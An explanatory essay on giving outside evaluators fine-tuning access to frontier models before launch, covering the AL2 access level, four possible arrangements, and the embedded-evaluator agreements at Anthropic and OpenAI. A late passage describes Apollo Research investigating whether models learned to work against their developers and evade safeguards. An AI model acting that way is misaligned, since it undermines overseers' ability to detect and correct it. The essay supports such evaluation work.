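Charnock and colleagues call AL2 "the state of the art" partly because OpenAI had already offered supervised fine-tuning on custom data. But OpenAI offered this to customers, on models it had already released. No lab is known to have given an outside evaluator all the access AL2 includes before launch. They acknowledge that they relied on public information and could have misjudged what labs provide. For example, they wrote that no lab appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, although xAI had reported over five weeks for Grok 4.

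The argument that AL2 is "clearly within reach" is mainly about security, and it holds for supervised fine-tuning on custom data because the weights stay on the lab's servers.

They cover engineering in less detail. To save staff time, they suggest following common standards and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. That would shorten negotiations, but engineers would still have to get training and serving to work on a new model, and in the last month before launch their time is scarcer than computing power.

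Charnock and colleagues also warn that the model may change during a 20-day evaluation. This is less of a problem for supervised fine-tuning than it sounds, because once the evaluator has found data and settings that work on a near-final checkpoint, it can repeat that one short training run on the final weights. Repeating the tests would take longer than the training.

AL2 therefore seems feasible for a lab that already fine-tunes its models internally and starts preparing more than a month before launch. Feasibility is less clear for reinforcement fine-tuning on hacking tasks, which also needs practice networks and graders that the lab is willing to approve.

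### Four ways to arrange it

A lab could provide fine-tuning in several ways. The timings below are rough estimates based on the engineering and staffing problems described earlier.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | How soon it could start | What stays confidential | How independent the result is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab trains on the evaluator's data | The evaluator prepares data and tests the result; lab staff run the training | Within days, if the lab fine-tunes internally | The lab's weights and methods, but not the evaluator's training data | Least, because the lab controls the effort |
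| The evaluator uses the lab's tools on site | The evaluator, with help from lab staff | Several weeks, for vetting and instruction | The weights, but fewer of the lab's methods | Fairly independent, though it relies on the lab's help |
| A restricted adapter service opens before launch | The lab builds the service; the evaluator runs the training | Days if the service exists, perhaps months if not | The weights and most design details; the lab could read the evaluator's data but wouldn't need to | Most, because the evaluator controls the data and settings |
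| Outsiders get parity with internal testers | Depends on how the lab's own team works | When internal testing starts | Depends on the tools involved | Limited by what the lab chose to do itself |

Starting with its next model, a lab could do the fine-tuning itself on evaluators' data. OpenAI did something similar when it helped SK Telecom tune GPT-4. But the lab has an interest in a low score, and even an honest team might stop after one hurried attempt.

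It would help if the lab and the evaluator agreed in writing, before training starts, on the checkpoint, the number of runs and the range of settings. The lab could also hand over the training records and let the evaluator query every tuned version. The evaluator could ask the lab to run the same procedure on an older model that the evaluator had already tuned itself. If the lab's version improved much less than the evaluator's, the evaluator would know that something had gone wrong. The lab's trainers would not need to see the test questions in advance.

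Working on site gives evaluators more control and makes problems easier to fix, which matters most for reinforcement fine-tuning. Under the Code, labs run background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to unreleased weights, and they would presumably want the same for visiting evaluators. Evaluators may also learn more than the lab wants, because training software often displays the names and sizes of a model's layers. A lab that keeps its architecture secret would have to hide those details behind a simpler interface, which would give it much of what it needed for an adapter service.

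The adapter service is the best long-term arrangement for supervised fine-tuning. Several evaluators could use it at once, and each could make as many attempts as its budget allowed without waiting for lab staff. A lab that already plans to let customers tune a model on launch day might only have to open the service a month early, with stricter account security and an exemption from the filters on training data. A lab with no such product could run training jobs for evaluators until it built one.

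### Who has to justify the access

Apollo Research and AVERI have proposed parity, meaning that outside evaluators would get access equivalent to whatever a lab's internal evaluators had relied on. The lab could refuse only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well.

Under this rule, a lab that never fine-tunes a model for its own tests would not have to give outsiders fine-tuning access, which might discourage labs from fine-tuning for tests at all. The Code's elicitation standard partly closes this loophole, because a signatory that skipped fine-tuning would have to show that its own tests were still state of the art. Parity also works only if labs disclose their testing methods, since outsiders would need to know what the internal team had done.

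The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, by contrast recommends giving outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and only after they show they can protect it. Someone checking the lab's own results may need documents and enough access to repeat the tests, while someone using independent methods usually needs more hands-on work with the model. Even then, the Forum thinks a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training could help. It doesn't discuss fine-tuning access.

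The Forum has good reasons to be careful, since few organisations can do this work well and a careless one could leak secrets. But an evaluator can fine-tune a model while learning very little about how the lab built it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a lab worried about trade secrets could offer deeper access to the model instead of more information about it. So a lab could follow the Forum's principle and still train its model on an evaluator's examples.

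The Frontier Model Forum also reports that adversarial tests often find that safety training has made only shallow changes and left harmful capabilities accessible. Evaluators give a similar reason for wanting to fine-tune. Apollo Research's default therefore seems better for models near a danger threshold, provided the evaluator meets the lab's security requirements. For a minor update to a low-risk model, the Forum's approach would save everyone time.

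### Evaluators inside the labs

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first named Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

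Control over publication was more contentious. Sources told Reuters that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, despite having promised them editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR is free to criticise in public.

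Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

The reports don't say whether the team may fine-tune Claude. If Anthropic's risk assessment teams can, "roughly the same access" should include it, but fine-tuning could conflict with the rule about architecture. An adapter service or training by Anthropic's staff would avoid that conflict.

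Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. If Anthropic offered fine-tuning only in the top tier, it would exclude an evaluator that knows which biological skills to train for. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review.

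OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. It said the four groups would receive internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs", which could include checkpoints, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

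Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model trying to do so. OpenAI has promised them "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which might include fine-tuning, though the published terms don't mention it. They may not need fine-tuning much, because their questions are more about how a model behaves than about the limits of its skills.

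An embedded team that wanted to measure hacking or biology skills would have a much stronger reason to ask for fine-tuning access. It would also have more time than outside evaluators usually get. Four months is about 85 business days, more than four times the 20 that the Code suggests. That is long enough to write good training data, practise on an early checkpoint and repeat the best run on the final model.
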